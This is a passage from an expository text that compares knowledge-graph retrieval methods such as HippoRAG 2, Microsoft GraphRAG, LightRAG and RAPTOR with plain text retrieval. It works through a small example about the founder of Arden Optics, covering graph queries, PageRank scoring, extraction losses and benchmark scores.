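A formal query describes a pattern with blanks in it, and the database returns everything that fits. The standard language for RDF is SPARQL. Leaving out the lines that define the names, the Arden Optics question looks like this:

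```
SELECT ?city WHERE {
  ?person :founded :ArdenOptics .
  ?person :bornIn ?city .
}
```

The words that begin with a question mark are the blanks. The database finds a triple that fits the first line of the pattern and fills in Mira Holt as the person. It then looks for a triple with her as the head entity and "born in" as the relation, and fills in Tromsø as the city. Bergen doesn't fit because "has office in" is not part of the pattern, and Oslo doesn't fit because Jon Holt did not found the company.

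Cypher, a common language for property graphs, draws the same pattern with arrows:

```
MATCH (city)<-[:BORN_IN]-(person)-[:FOUNDED]->(:Company {name: "Arden Optics"})
RETURN city.name
```

Formal queries can also count and filter. To count the company founders born in Tromsø, the query replaces Arden Optics with a blank and the city with Tromsø, then adds an instruction to count the people who match. Further conditions can restrict the count, for example to founders of companies started after 2020. A top-*k* search handles such questions badly. If the collection mentions 40 founders from Tromsø and the search returns ten passages, the reader sees at most part of the list and cannot tell how much is missing.

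Users ask questions in ordinary language, so a language model usually has to translate them into a query language such as Cypher. Tadayon and Gupta put the graph's structure and a list of fund names into the prompt and report that more than 90% of the translations into Cypher were accurate. The remaining errors can be hard to notice. If the model writes FOUNDED_BY where the graph has FOUNDED, the database returns nothing, just as it would if nobody had recorded the fact. Counts can also be wrong because they include only what is in the graph, so if extraction missed one founder, the total is one too low.

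With this method, a query for "founded" would not find "has founded" or "founds". The method therefore suits curated graphs, or extracted graphs with a fixed list of relation names.

### Following edges from the question

Other systems start from the entities in the question and explore the graph around them. In the usual method, as *KET-RAG* (2025) describes it, the system finds the nodes whose embeddings are most similar to the question's, takes the part of the graph around them, and writes it out as text for the reader. Local search in Microsoft GraphRAG works this way. According to Microsoft's *Local Search*, the program starts from the entities most similar to the question, collects connected entities and relationships, and adds passages from the original documents.

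The program has to decide how many steps to take. From Arden Optics, one step reaches Mira Holt and Bergen, and a second step reaches Tromsø and Jon Holt. Two steps are enough here, but in a real graph the number of entities grows quickly with each step. If every entity leads to 20 new ones, two steps reach 400 entities and three reach 8,000. Most of them have nothing to do with the question, so the reader would again get the kind of distracting material that text retrieval produces.

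Relation names can narrow the search. A language model can turn the question into a path, "founded by, then born in", and the program follows only edges that match. It starts at Arden Optics, follows "founded" backwards to Mira Holt, and then follows "born in" to Tromsø. No other path in the graph has these two relations in this order. The program can also compare names by their embeddings, which a formal query can't do, so it could accept "founds" as well.

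*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses keywords instead of a planned path. A language model first writes a short profile of every entity and relation, based on the text they came from. An entity's index key is its name, and a relation can have several keys, including broader themes. When a question arrives, a model extracts specific keywords, which the program matches to entities, and general keywords, which it matches to relations. The program then adds the immediate neighbours of everything it found and gives the profiles, along with excerpts from the original text, to the model that writes the answer.

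For the Arden Optics question, the specific keyword "Arden Optics" would retrieve its neighbours, Mira Holt and Bergen, but not Tromsø, which is two steps away. Retrieving Tromsø would require a general keyword such as "birthplace", which would match Jon Holt's birth in Oslo equally well and, in a larger collection, everyone else's birth too. The reader would then have to connect the facts itself.

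LightRAG is also easy to update. It extracts a small graph from each new document and adds the nodes and edges to the existing graph without reprocessing the old documents. Guo and colleagues contrast this with systems that have to rebuild their whole index.

Two methods from 2026 use trained models to decide which part of the graph to keep. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *LSP-RAG*, search one step at a time:

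1. Find the entities in the question and make them the starting points.
2. List every triple that touches a starting point, in either direction.
3. Score each triple against the question and what the search has already explored, and keep the best *M*.
4. Make the newly reached entities the next starting points, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.

With *M* = 1, a good scorer would keep the triple about the founder in the first round and the one about her birth in the second. But some useful triples look irrelevant on their own. A vague relation such as "related to" gives the scorer little information, even when it links a singer to the collaborator a question is about.

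The method therefore feeds a numerical summary of the previous round into the scorer. It also uses several scorers at once, which share one small language model but have different trained inputs. For a question *q*, a triple *x* and round *t*, the final score is

$$S(q,x,t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(q,x,t)\,s_k(q,x,t)$$

where *s*ₖ is the score from scorer *k* and αₖ is its weight, which depends on the question and the triple. The weights add up to 1. As printed, the formula for the summary averages over all the triples that the previous round considered, including those it rejected. After the first round of the Arden Optics search, the summary would give the Bergen office as much weight as the founder.

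In *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) choose the whole subgraph with a neural network that works directly on graphs. The entities in the question start with the question's embedding, and all others start at zero. In each layer, every entity receives information from its neighbours, adjusted for the relation between them, so information from the question travels one edge further. The researchers trained the network by hiding the entity at one end of a known triple and having the network predict it.

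A second component then estimates which entities to keep. Its training rewards subgraphs that contain enough information and penalises large ones, without needing examples of correct subgraphs. For the Arden Optics question, the ideal subgraph would be Arden Optics, Mira Holt, Tromsø and the two edges that join them. The program writes the subgraph's paths into the prompt so the reader doesn't have to infer how the facts connect from a loose list of triples.

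### Personalised PageRank

PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages, scores the nodes of a graph by how often a random walker would visit them. In the personalised version, the walker regularly jumps back to chosen starting nodes, called seeds, so nodes near the seeds score higher. The update rule, as *TAGGRAPH* (2026) gives it for a search of past conversations, is

$$x^{(k+1)}=\alpha M^{\top}x^{(k)}+(1-\alpha)s$$

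Here *x* holds each node's current score, and *s* holds each seed's share of the restarts. The matrix *M* divides a node's score among its neighbours, equally if all edges have the same weight. The damping factor α is the share of the score that moves along edges at each step, and the rest returns to the seeds.

Suppose Arden Optics is the only seed, α is 0.5, and the walker can cross edges in both directions. In the first step, half the score returns to Arden Optics, and its two neighbours share the other half equally. In the second step, half of Mira Holt's 0.25 goes to her three neighbours in equal shares, so Tromsø gets 0.042. Bergen gets 0.125 directly from Arden Optics. The last column shows the scores once they settle after many steps.

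| Node | Start | After one step | After two steps | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden Optics | 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.605 |
| Mira Holt | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Bergen | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.151 |
| Tromsø | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Jon Holt | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.033 |
| Oslo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |

Bergen scores three times as high as Tromsø after two steps, and about five times as high once the scores settle. This is because PageRank measures closeness, and Bergen, the wrong city, is closer to the company. The path query found Tromsø because it used the relation names, which PageRank does not use.

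### HippoRAG 2

*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) presents HippoRAG 2, which combines PageRank with relation names. The system uses the graph only to choose passages, and the reader model receives their original text.

To build the graph, a language model extracts triples from each passage without a fixed list of relation names. The heads and tails of these triples become nodes called phrases. The program joins two phrases with a "synonym" edge if their embeddings have a similarity above 0.8, so "Arden" and "Arden Optics" could be connected without being merged. Each passage also becomes a node, with an edge to every phrase extracted from it.

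When a question arrives, the system does the following:

1. It compares the question's embedding with the embedding of every triple and takes the five most similar triples.
2. A language model removes the irrelevant ones. If none remain, the system falls back on ordinary embedding search.
3. Up to five phrases from the remaining triples become seeds. All the passages become seeds too, but the program multiplies their similarity to the question by 0.05, so each has little influence.
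4. Personalised PageRank runs with α = 0.5, and the reader receives the passages with the highest scores.

The system matches whole triples to the question, so relation names affect the first two steps. The original HippoRAG matched only entity names. In tests on three sets of multi-hop questions, matching whole triples raised the share of needed passages that ranked in the top five from 74.6% to 87.1%.

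One of the researchers' examples, which closely resembles the Arden Optics question, is which county the birthplace of the footballer Erik Hort belongs to. The system kept two triples, which give his birthplace as Montebello and as New York, and used Montebello as a seed. The passage about the village of Montebello, which gives the county but doesn't mention Hort, then ranked third. The top three results of an ordinary embedding search did not include that passage, but did include one about Hertfordshire, probably because the name resembles "Hort".

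For the Arden Optics question, the best-matching triple would be (Mira Holt, founded, Arden Optics), so Mira Holt and Arden Optics would both be seeds. If all edges have equal weight and the small passage weights are left out, the final scores are 0.056 for P1 and P2, 0.043 for P4, and 0.032 for P3 and P5. P3 still ranks below the passage about Bergen because the Mira Holt node has more neighbours than the Arden Optics node and so passes less of its score to each. This wouldn't matter with five passages in the prompt. In a large collection, P3 would have an advantage over the thousands of passages with no connection to Mira Holt, which an embedding search doesn't give it.

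Most of the graph's edges are synonym edges. For MuSiQue, the extraction produced about 141,000 relation edges and the similarity test produced about 1.13 million synonym edges, which is four fifths of the total and 13 synonym edges for every phrase. Few phrases have that many true synonyms, so a large share of the graph's edges must connect phrases that are only similar. PageRank spreads the score along these edges as well.

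Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 questions for which the top five passages did not include everything needed. In 18 cases, the language model had removed every triple. One of these questions was about the religion of Bernhard Lichtenberg, and the model discarded the triple identifying him as a Roman Catholic priest, the first fact needed for the search. In half of the 100 cases, at least half of the phrases the system had linked to the question appeared in the needed passages, but PageRank still ranked one or more of those passages too low.

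Later work tries to correct the ranking by changing the edge weights for each question. *MemORAI* (2026) points out that spreading the score uniformly favours nodes with many neighbours and can rank a relevant node with few neighbours too low. It therefore gives an edge more weight when its content matches the question. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) makes a similar change to HippoRAG 2.

The Arden Optics graph shows why this can work. Suppose "founded" and "born in" match the question and have a weight of 1, while "has office in" and "brother of" have a weight of 0.1. With Arden Optics as the only seed, Tromsø then scores 0.108 after two steps and Bergen scores 0.023. These weights are invented, and the result depends on the system recognising that "founded" and "born in" match the question.

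### Summaries of groups of entities

The methods described so far would not do well on the question "What are the main themes of these documents?", because no single entity, path or passage contains the answer. Edge and colleagues designed Microsoft GraphRAG for such questions. It divides the graph into groups of closely connected entities, called communities, and has a language model write a report on each one before anyone asks a question.

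The system finds communities with the Leiden algorithm, which commonly looks for a division with high modularity. Modularity compares the share of edges that fall inside the groups with the share one would expect if the edges were placed at random:

$$Q=\sum_{c}\left[\frac{w_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *m* is the total weight of all edges, *w*꜀ is the weight of the edges inside group *c*, and *d*꜀ is the sum, over the nodes in *c*, of the weights of each node's edges. If every edge in the Arden Optics graph has a weight of 1, the best division has three pairs (Arden Optics with Bergen, Mira Holt with Tromsø, and Jon Holt with Oslo) and a modularity of 0.26. The report on the company would then mention Bergen but not the founder's birthplace, which would be in another report.

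However, Edge and colleagues set the weight of an edge to the number of times the model extracted the relationship. P1 and P2 both say that Mira Holt founded the company, so that edge has a weight of 2. The best division now puts Arden Optics, Bergen, Mira Holt and Tromsø in one group and Jon Holt and Oslo in the other, with a modularity of 0.21. The repetition happens to help here, but copies of a single press release can also change which facts the program summarises together.

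In a real graph, the program keeps dividing communities until none can be divided further, which produces several levels. A collection of podcast transcripts with about a million tokens gave 34 communities at the top level and 1,310 at the lowest. For the smallest communities, the model receives descriptions of the entities and relationships, starting with the best-connected ones, until the prompt is full. If a larger community's descriptions don't fit, the program replaces some of those descriptions with the reports already written on the smaller communities within it.

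To answer a question about the whole collection, the program takes all the reports from one level, shuffles them and splits them into batches. A language model answers the question from each batch separately and rates how helpful its answer is from 0 to 100. The program discards answers rated 0 and adds the rest to a new prompt, highest-rated first, until the prompt is full. The model then combines them into a final answer.

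When a question arrives, this procedure reads every report at the chosen level instead of searching the graph. For the podcasts, the reports total about 27,000 tokens at the top level and 746,000 at the lowest. A detail such as Mira Holt's birthplace reaches the final answer only if the model kept it each time it condensed the text. Microsoft's *Query Engine* therefore recommends this global search for questions about a whole collection and local search for questions about particular entities. Another option, DRIFT search, uses the community reports to turn a question about an entity into more detailed follow-up questions.

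### RAPTOR, a tree without entities

*RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) also writes summaries in advance, and comparisons often list it with the graph systems, but it extracts no entities or relations. It splits the text into passages of about 100 tokens, groups passages with similar embeddings, and has a language model summarise each group. It then embeds the summaries, groups them the same way and summarises again, until no further grouping is possible. The result is a tree with the original passages at the bottom and the broadest summaries at the top. A passage can belong to several groups, because it may touch on several subjects.

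A search can start at the top level, pick the summaries most similar to the question, and then do the same among the texts they cover, level by level. Or it can ignore the levels and compare the question with every passage and summary. Sarthi and colleagues found that the second method worked better in a small test, since it can return broad summaries for a broad question and single passages for a narrow one. The language model added minor errors to about 4% of the summaries the researchers checked.

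The tree and the community reports differ mainly in how they form groups, and a system can combine them. *Storyline Trees* (2026), a study of long narratives, includes a version of RAPTOR that groups texts by finding communities in a graph.

In the Arden Optics corpus, RAPTOR would probably group P3 with P5, because both are about where a Holt was born. Their summary might read "Arden's Mira Holt was born in Tromsø, and her brother Jon in Oslo." This summary is closer to the question than P3 is, since it mentions both Arden and a birthplace, so an ordinary similarity search might find it. But it leaves out who founded the company, so the reader would also need P1 or P2.

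## The argument that knowledge graphs ground answers more precisely

The path query for the Arden Optics question returned only Tromsø, while the top three passages from a text search contained a repeated fact and a wrong city. Advocates of graph retrieval expect the same advantage in general. In their survey *Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that text retrieval repeats information, makes prompts too long and misses the relations between documents. A graph condenses the text and states the relations explicitly, so a system can retrieve the information needed to answer the question. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, add that this reduces errors caused by ambiguous wording.

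In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Text passages carry much that the question doesn't need.
2. A triple states one fact about identified entities, so fetching triples brings in less.
3. The facts that the question needs are in the graph, and they are correct.
4. A graph search finds them.
5. The reader answers better from short, exact evidence than from long passages.

Advocates often make a separate claim as well, that a person can inspect the path through the graph as the reason for the answer.

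### Surplus text

The first premise is largely true. *Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) calls retrieved passages "homogeneous and redundant", and the experiments on repeated and distracting passages support that description. But a text system can remove surplus text too. Li and colleagues describe DSLR, which selects the sentences relevant to the question and puts them back together in their original order. Advocates of graphs can reply that trimming doesn't connect facts. Shortening P1 would not lead a program to P3, whereas a graph links the two facts through Mira Holt's node.

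Surplus text also does less harm than it used to. In the tests by Sourati and colleagues, missing evidence was a bigger problem than surplus text for the newer models. A method that removes surplus text but loses some of the facts is therefore a worse tradeoff for these models than it was for the models of 2024.

### What a triple leaves out

Suppose the collection also contained the sentence "Arden's first workshop may have been built by Jon Holt in 2019." A model would probably extract (first workshop, built by, Jon Holt), which drops the doubt and the date. The table gives three more examples. The one about Christopher Nolan comes from *Wikontic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2025), and the sentences about Einstein and Rachel come from *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

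| Sentence | Possible triple | What the triple loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Arden's first workshop may have been built by Jon Holt in 2019." | (first workshop, built by, Jon Holt) | The doubt and the date |
| "In 2010, Christopher Nolan directed the science fiction movie Inception" | (Nolan, directed, Inception) | The date |
| "Rachel reluctantly agreed to go running with Phoebe" | (Rachel, agreed to run with, Phoebe) | Her reluctance |
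| "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" | (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity) | The "not", which makes the triple false |

Amiraz and colleagues found that passages offering a wrong answer as a possibility were especially distracting. When a passage says the workshop "may have been built" by Jon Holt, the reader model can at least take the uncertainty into account. It can't do that if it is given only the triple, which records that Holt built the workshop and leaves out the "may".

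Wikidata handles part of this problem with qualifiers, which are extra fields attached to a triple. Chepurova and colleagues have a language model extract similar fields from text, so the Nolan triple also includes "point in time: 2010". *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE-KG, a system with eight such fields, including time, place, operating conditions and uncertainty. In a test on 25 articles, a search of its graphs recovered 91.4% of the facts when the graphs included qualifiers and 82.4% when they didn't, a larger drop than removing any other component caused.

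Qualifiers help only if the rest of the system uses them. A formal query for the workshop's builder returns only Jon Holt's name, even if the triple has a note of doubt, unless the query also specifies the note. Each added field also makes the triple longer and more like the sentence it replaced.

The other remedy is to keep the text. Some systems attach descriptions to the nodes and edges, which *PathRAG* (2025) explains as a way to limit the information lost in conversion. Zhuang and colleagues extract no relations and instead link entities to the sentences and passages that mention them. The reader then receives the original passages, as it does in HippoRAG 2. These passages preserve qualifiers and negations such as "may" and "not", but the claim that graph retrieval brings in less text no longer applies.

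The argument doesn't always hold for other graph systems either. On a set of medical questions, Zhuang and colleagues rated the relevance of the retrieved material at 62.9% for plain text retrieval and between 36.9% and 54.6% for graph methods such as LightRAG and HippoRAG. The graph methods found somewhat more of the needed evidence, but they also retrieved loosely connected material.

### How much of the text survives extraction

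*KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called MINE, which measures how much of a text's information a graph preserves. It uses 100 articles of about 1,000 words each, written by a language model on topics from art to psychology. A model lists 15 facts from each article, and the researchers check that the article contains them. The system under test then builds a graph of the article. For each fact, a program finds the nodes most similar to it, collects everything within two steps of them, and asks a language model whether the fact follows from that material alone. The score is the share of facts that do.

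Abolhasani and colleagues later repeated the test with several systems. They also divided the number of words in each graph's triples by the number of words in the article. OpenIE is an older extraction tool that doesn't use a large language model, and AutoSchemaKG is a recent system that creates its own categories for entities and relations.

| System | Facts recovered, earlier results | Facts recovered, later test | Words in triples per word of text |
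|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE | 30% | 56% | 3.20 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 48% | 48% | 0.39 |
| KGGen | 66% | 64% | 0.49 |
| Wikontic | 86% | not tested | not tested |
| TRACE-KG | not tested | 90% | 0.96 |
| AutoSchemaKG | not tested | 95% | 3.60 |

Mo and colleagues reported the earlier results, except for Wikontic's, which came from its developers. OpenIE's score nearly doubled in the later test, which used a newer judge, so small differences between scores from different papers mean little.

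The last column is evidence against the idea that a graph condenses a text without losing much. The two graphs that were much shorter than the articles lost at least a third of the facts. TRACE-KG kept 90% of them in about as many words as the original, and AutoSchemaKG kept 95% in 3.6 times as many, partly because it copied long phrases from the text into its nodes. The prompt can still be short even when the graph is long, because a search fetches only part of the graph.

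These losses matter more for multi-hop questions, which are also the questions that most need a graph. If extraction keeps each fact with probability *p*, and the losses are independent, the graph contains both facts needed for a two-step question with probability *p*². That is 44% for a graph that keeps 66% of the facts and 81% for one that keeps 90%. These figures may be too low if extraction keeps the facts people ask about more often than the average fact.

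Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG*, show how much such gaps can matter. After a first answer, their system has the model list what information is still missing, searches the original text for it, and adds the facts that the graph had left out. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions, ten rounds of this increased the number of edges by 15%, from 69,866 to 80,472, and raised exact match from 48.1% to 59.8%. The test questions guided the additions, so the graph became more complete for those questions, not in general.

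Better models narrow the gap. With the same TRACE-KG pipeline, the share of facts recovered from 25 articles rose from 75.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 83.2% with GPT-4o and 91.4% with GPT-5. All three models are old, and current ones would probably recover more.

MINE measures only whether facts are present, so a graph could score 100% and still contain hundreds of false triples. Abolhasani and colleagues checked accuracy by comparing 64 of TRACE-KG's triples with the passages they came from. Half the triples came from successful fact checks and half from failed ones. In the successful group, 88 of the 96 heads, relations and tails matched the passage, compared with 77 of 96 in the failed group. Four of the 192 parts were invented. Most of the other errors made a statement vaguer or changed its meaning.

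A triple is accurate only if all three parts are. The counts imply that between 24 and 28 of the 32 triples in the successful group were fully accurate, and between 13 and 23 in the failed group. Less careful methods do worse. *GraphMERT* (2025) reports that the model Qwen3-32B extracted a graph about diabetes and then, when used as a judge, rejected many of its own triples. The model had often chosen a relation because the relation's name resembled the wording of the text, even though the meaning was different.

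### One name or two

A graph can link facts from different documents only if the software that builds it recognises that they concern the same entity. Mo and colleagues have a language model read the list of extracted names and group those that mean the same. They acknowledge that it sometimes merges too much or too little. One group they cite as a success contains "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses". Grouping these words is reasonable for an ordinary article, but computer security specialists use "weakness" for a type of flaw and "vulnerability" for a particular flaw that can be exploited.

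Sometimes neither merging similar nodes nor keeping them separate is right. Gao and Metaxas (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Edges*, found separate nodes for "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies" in a graph of one MINE article. Keeping these nodes separate breaks the paths between related facts, but merging them would imply that male butterflies lay eggs.

Abolhasani and colleagues tested merging on three related technical standards totaling 83 pages. Processing the documents together reduced 638 mentions to 285 entities, compared with 403 when the system processed each document separately. They reviewed 249 of the system's decisions and found 11 false merges and 16 harmful changes to an entity's name or description. Among 120 of the resulting entities, nine still had duplicates. False merges made up 4.4% of the reviewed decisions, but some of those decisions were to leave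 an entity alone, so the share of merges that were wrong must be higher. Each false merge also affects every later question whose path runs through the merged node.

### Keeping a graph current

If Mira Holt leaves Arden Optics, a text system only has to index the announcement. A graph system has to extract the new fact, match it to the right person, and determine whether the facts already in the graph are now outdated, were wrong, or still hold. Extraction alone takes considerable work. TRACE-KG made 876 model calls and ran for 2.8 hours to process the 83 pages of standards.

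According to *T-GRAG* (2025), existing graph systems just add new information to the old. Such a graph might hold both (Mira Holt, runs, Arden Optics) and (Mira Holt, left, Arden Optics), with nothing to show which came later. A text index also holds outdated passages, but a passage often contains a date or a phrase such as "last month" that the triple omits.

Each triple needs its own period of validity because the document's date may not show when the fact was true. *NuggetIndex* (2026) notes that a document from 2023 may describe events of 2020, and a document from 2018 may state a fact that remained true until 2022. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that records when a fact holds and lets later documents override earlier ones. The override rule works for a steady stream of updates, but it could restore an outdated fact if the system orders documents by when they were loaded and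 someone loads an old archive last.

The graph does have the advantage of being easier to update. When a fact changes, an editor can correct a single triple, and every later search will use the correction. In a text collection, the old claim may survive in dozens of passages. But someone has to notice the change and trust the graph enough to maintain it.

### Searching a graph with gaps

Advocates also expect a graph to make searching easier. *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a program can follow chains of relations and ignore everything off the path. This works only if the chain is unbroken. Gao and Metaxas report that KGGen's graphs of the MINE articles had an average of 102 nodes and 72 edges. Connecting 102 nodes takes at least 101 edges, so these graphs have, on average, at least 30 separate pieces, and a search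 along edges cannot cross between them.

Their method, INSES, adds temporary links while it searches:

1. A language model picks out the entities in the question, and the program starts from the most similar node for each.
2. The model reads all the triples that touch the current nodes, keeps the useful ones and decides whether they are sufficient to answer.
3. If they aren't, the program also jumps to nodes whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.8 to a current node, even if no edge joins them.
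4. The search continues from the new nodes, for up to six rounds.

The links last for only one question, so "butterflies" can lead to "female butterflies" without permanently merging the two. If following a link brings in unhelpful material, the model can discard it in the next round.

The researchers tested the parts of the method on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets, using the model GLM-4. In the full system, a router sends simple-looking questions to ordinary text retrieval. The table gives exact-match scores.

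| Search method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses among existing edges | 32% | 57% | 53% |
| With similarity jumps | 44% | 63% | 58% |
| With similarity jumps and router | 46% | 67% | 68% |

The jumps raised the score by 5 to 12 points, which suggests that many needed connections were missing from the edges. The router sent 86% of the HotpotQA questions to text retrieval, so most of the answers that produced the 68% did not come from the graph. The prompts also include the source text of each triple, and some of the graph's success may come from that text.

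On MINE, the researchers ran INSES on graphs from three builders and compared it with each builder's own search. Average accuracy rose by 4.7% on KGGen's graphs, 9.1% on Microsoft GraphRAG's and 27.5% on OpenIE's. OpenIE's graphs were the largest and noisiest, averaging 189 nodes, and a better search can filter out noise. Microsoft GraphRAG's graphs averaged only 14 nodes, and search can't recover facts that the builder never extracted.

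Similarity jumps can also connect the wrong things. In the paper's example, a question mentions Greenwood Laboratory School, which is in Springfield, Missouri, but the search jumps from "Springfield" to "Springfield Illinois". The jump appears to join two different cities.

*Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) takes another approach to imperfect graphs. Its experiments deliberately damage graphs by deleting edges that connect two parts of a question and removing fields such as dates and locations. Its proposed system falls back on text passages when the graph is inadequate. Both methods make graph search more reliable by borrowing from text retrieval, one using embeddings and the other using the passages.

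### Why a reader may need the surrounding prose

Some direct evidence suggests that models read triples well. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024) reports that models answered fact-heavy questions better from an unordered list of triples than from fluent text. In one of its two tests, a language model had written the text from those same triples, so the text could add no new information, unlike real passages, which contain what the triples leave out. Chepurova and colleagues answered multi-hop questions from triples alone, reaching an F1 of 76.0 on HotpotQA, so a carefully built graph can be enough for short factual answers.

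For each retrieved triple, Huang and colleagues' program finds the most similar sentence in the documents that mention the triple's head or tail, and adds that sentence to the prompt. This alone raised exact match from 40.0% to 48.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 42.0% to 49.4% on HotpotQA, so the triples on their own were not the best evidence to give the reader model. The researchers credit the restored context, but the sentences may instead have contained facts that the extraction had missed, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

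The original sentence can help even when the triple is accurate. It may show that "Arden" is the lens maker and not a person, or that the claim about the workshop comes from a rival company. It also lets a model reject a false triple, such as the one about Einstein, which it couldn't do from the triple alone. One sentence per triple is still much shorter than a full passage, so the premise holds in a weaker form: short evidence helps if it includes the words that limit the claim.

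### Paths as reasons

Li and colleagues say that Think-on-Graph, a method in which a language model explores a graph step by step, produces reasoning that people can verify. How far this is true depends on what produces the answer. With a formal query, the database computes the answer from the path, so the steps from Arden Optics to Mira Holt to Tromsø fully explain it. A language model that reads the same triples might instead answer from its parameters. A developer can test for this by changing Tromsø to Bodø in the graph and checking whether the answer changes.

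A clear path can also lead to a false answer. The false triple about Einstein's Nobel Prize looks as convincing as a true one, and a person would have to read the source sentence to find the error. TRACE-KG makes this possible by linking every node and edge to its source, but a text system that cites its passages allows the same check. The path adds the order in which the facts combine, so a person would need to check only two sentences for the Arden Optics question. PageRank scores and similarity jumps help less with checking, because neither states a relation that a person could verify.

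### Which sources suit a graph

Li and colleagues recommend knowledge graphs for fields where knowledge is fairly stable and well bounded, such as medicine, law and public policy. The form of the source matters at least as much as the field. Tadayon and Gupta could convert investment records into a graph without a model interpreting sentences, and their company needs those records to be accurate anyway. *KG-Infused RAG* (2025) uses graphs curated by people for similar reasons. Triples lose little information from such sources, the facts are mostly correct, and a formal query can find them.

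The main weakness of curated graphs is incomplete coverage. Mo and colleagues point out that even Wikidata lacks many relations, and *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) adds that graphs are costly to build and usually specialised to one domain. A graph cannot answer a question about anything its designers left out, however precise the rest of it is.

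The argument is much weaker for graphs extracted from unstructured text, even in the same field. A drug database fits naturally into triples, but a medical article may report that a drug helped some patients at a certain dose and may not help others, which is harder to express as a triple. In news, conversations and meeting notes, names also shift and facts soon change. For these sources, a graph is more useful as an index to the right passages than as a replacement for them.

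## Tests of graph retrieval against text retrieval

Comparisons of graph and text retrieval are hard to interpret when each system has its own passages, embedding model and reader, because any of these can change the score. Han, Shomer and colleagues (*RAG vs. GraphRAG*, 2025) kept them the same wherever they could. Every system used passages of about 256 tokens and the same embedding model. They saved what each system retrieved and gave it to the same readers, Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs. The figures here are from the version presented at the KDD conference in August 2026.

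The study covers four kinds of method: triples from an extracted graph, Microsoft GraphRAG's communities, HippoRAG 2's graph-guided choice of passages, and RAPTOR's tree of summaries. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the smaller reader model. Most questions in Natural Questions require one fact, while those in HotpotQA require several.

| Method | What the reader receives | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
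|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | Passages | 64.8 | 60.0 |
| Triples only | Triples | 34.3 | 25.0 |
| Triples with text | Triples and the text they came from | 50.3 | 42.6 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | Entities, relations and detailed community reports | 63.0 | 61.7 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | High-level community reports | 54.5 | 45.2 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Passages chosen with a graph | 61.0 | 63.0 |
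| RAPTOR | Passages and summaries | 60.0 | 61.3 |

Text retrieval did best on Natural Questions, and HippoRAG 2 led by three points on HotpotQA. Triples alone did badly on both, largely because the graphs were incomplete. The extracted graphs contained only 65.8% of the answer entities for HotpotQA and 65.5% of those for Natural Questions, so even a perfect search would have missed about a third of the answers. The retrieved triples contained the answer for only 39.2% of HotpotQA questions and 32.2% of Natural Questions questions, compared with 88.6% and 86.7% for text passages. The argument for graphs assumes that the needed facts are in the graph and that a search will find them, and these results contradict both assumptions.

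A better text retriever can matter more than a graph. *R²Adapter* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, using Llama-3.3-70B as the reader. Text retrieval averaged an F1 of 47.8 with BM25 and 60.7 with a strong embedding model, NV-Embed-v2. Microsoft GraphRAG (54.0) and RAPTOR (50.2) scored lower than text retrieval with NV-Embed-v2, but HippoRAG 2, which used the same embedding model, scored 65.8. Its lead over text retrieval with NV-Embed-v2 was 0.9 points on HotpotQA, 3.9 on MuSiQue and 10.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the benefit of a graph varies greatly even among multi-hop questions.

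### Dates, comparisons and questions without an answer

Han and colleagues also used MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles, grouped by type of reasoning. Inference questions require the reader to identify something from clues in several articles, and temporal questions concern the order of events. The correct response to an unanswerable question is that the articles don't contain enough information. The table gives the percentage of correct responses with the smaller reader.

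| Method | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 55.8 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 98.7 | 41.2 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 | 69.0 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 91.5 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 | 70.3 |
| RAPTOR | 91.9 | 55.3 | 45.3 | 90.0 | 68.8 |

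The largest gains were on temporal questions, where HippoRAG 2 and both Microsoft searches scored about 20 points higher than text retrieval. RAPTOR gained almost 15 points without extracting any entities or relations, which suggests that much of this improvement may not require a knowledge graph.

The same methods did worse on unanswerable questions. With global search, the reader answered about four in five of them instead of declining. A community report on a broad subject nearly always contains something that could pass for an answer. The high score for triples is less impressive because a reader that receives few useful facts will often decline to answer.

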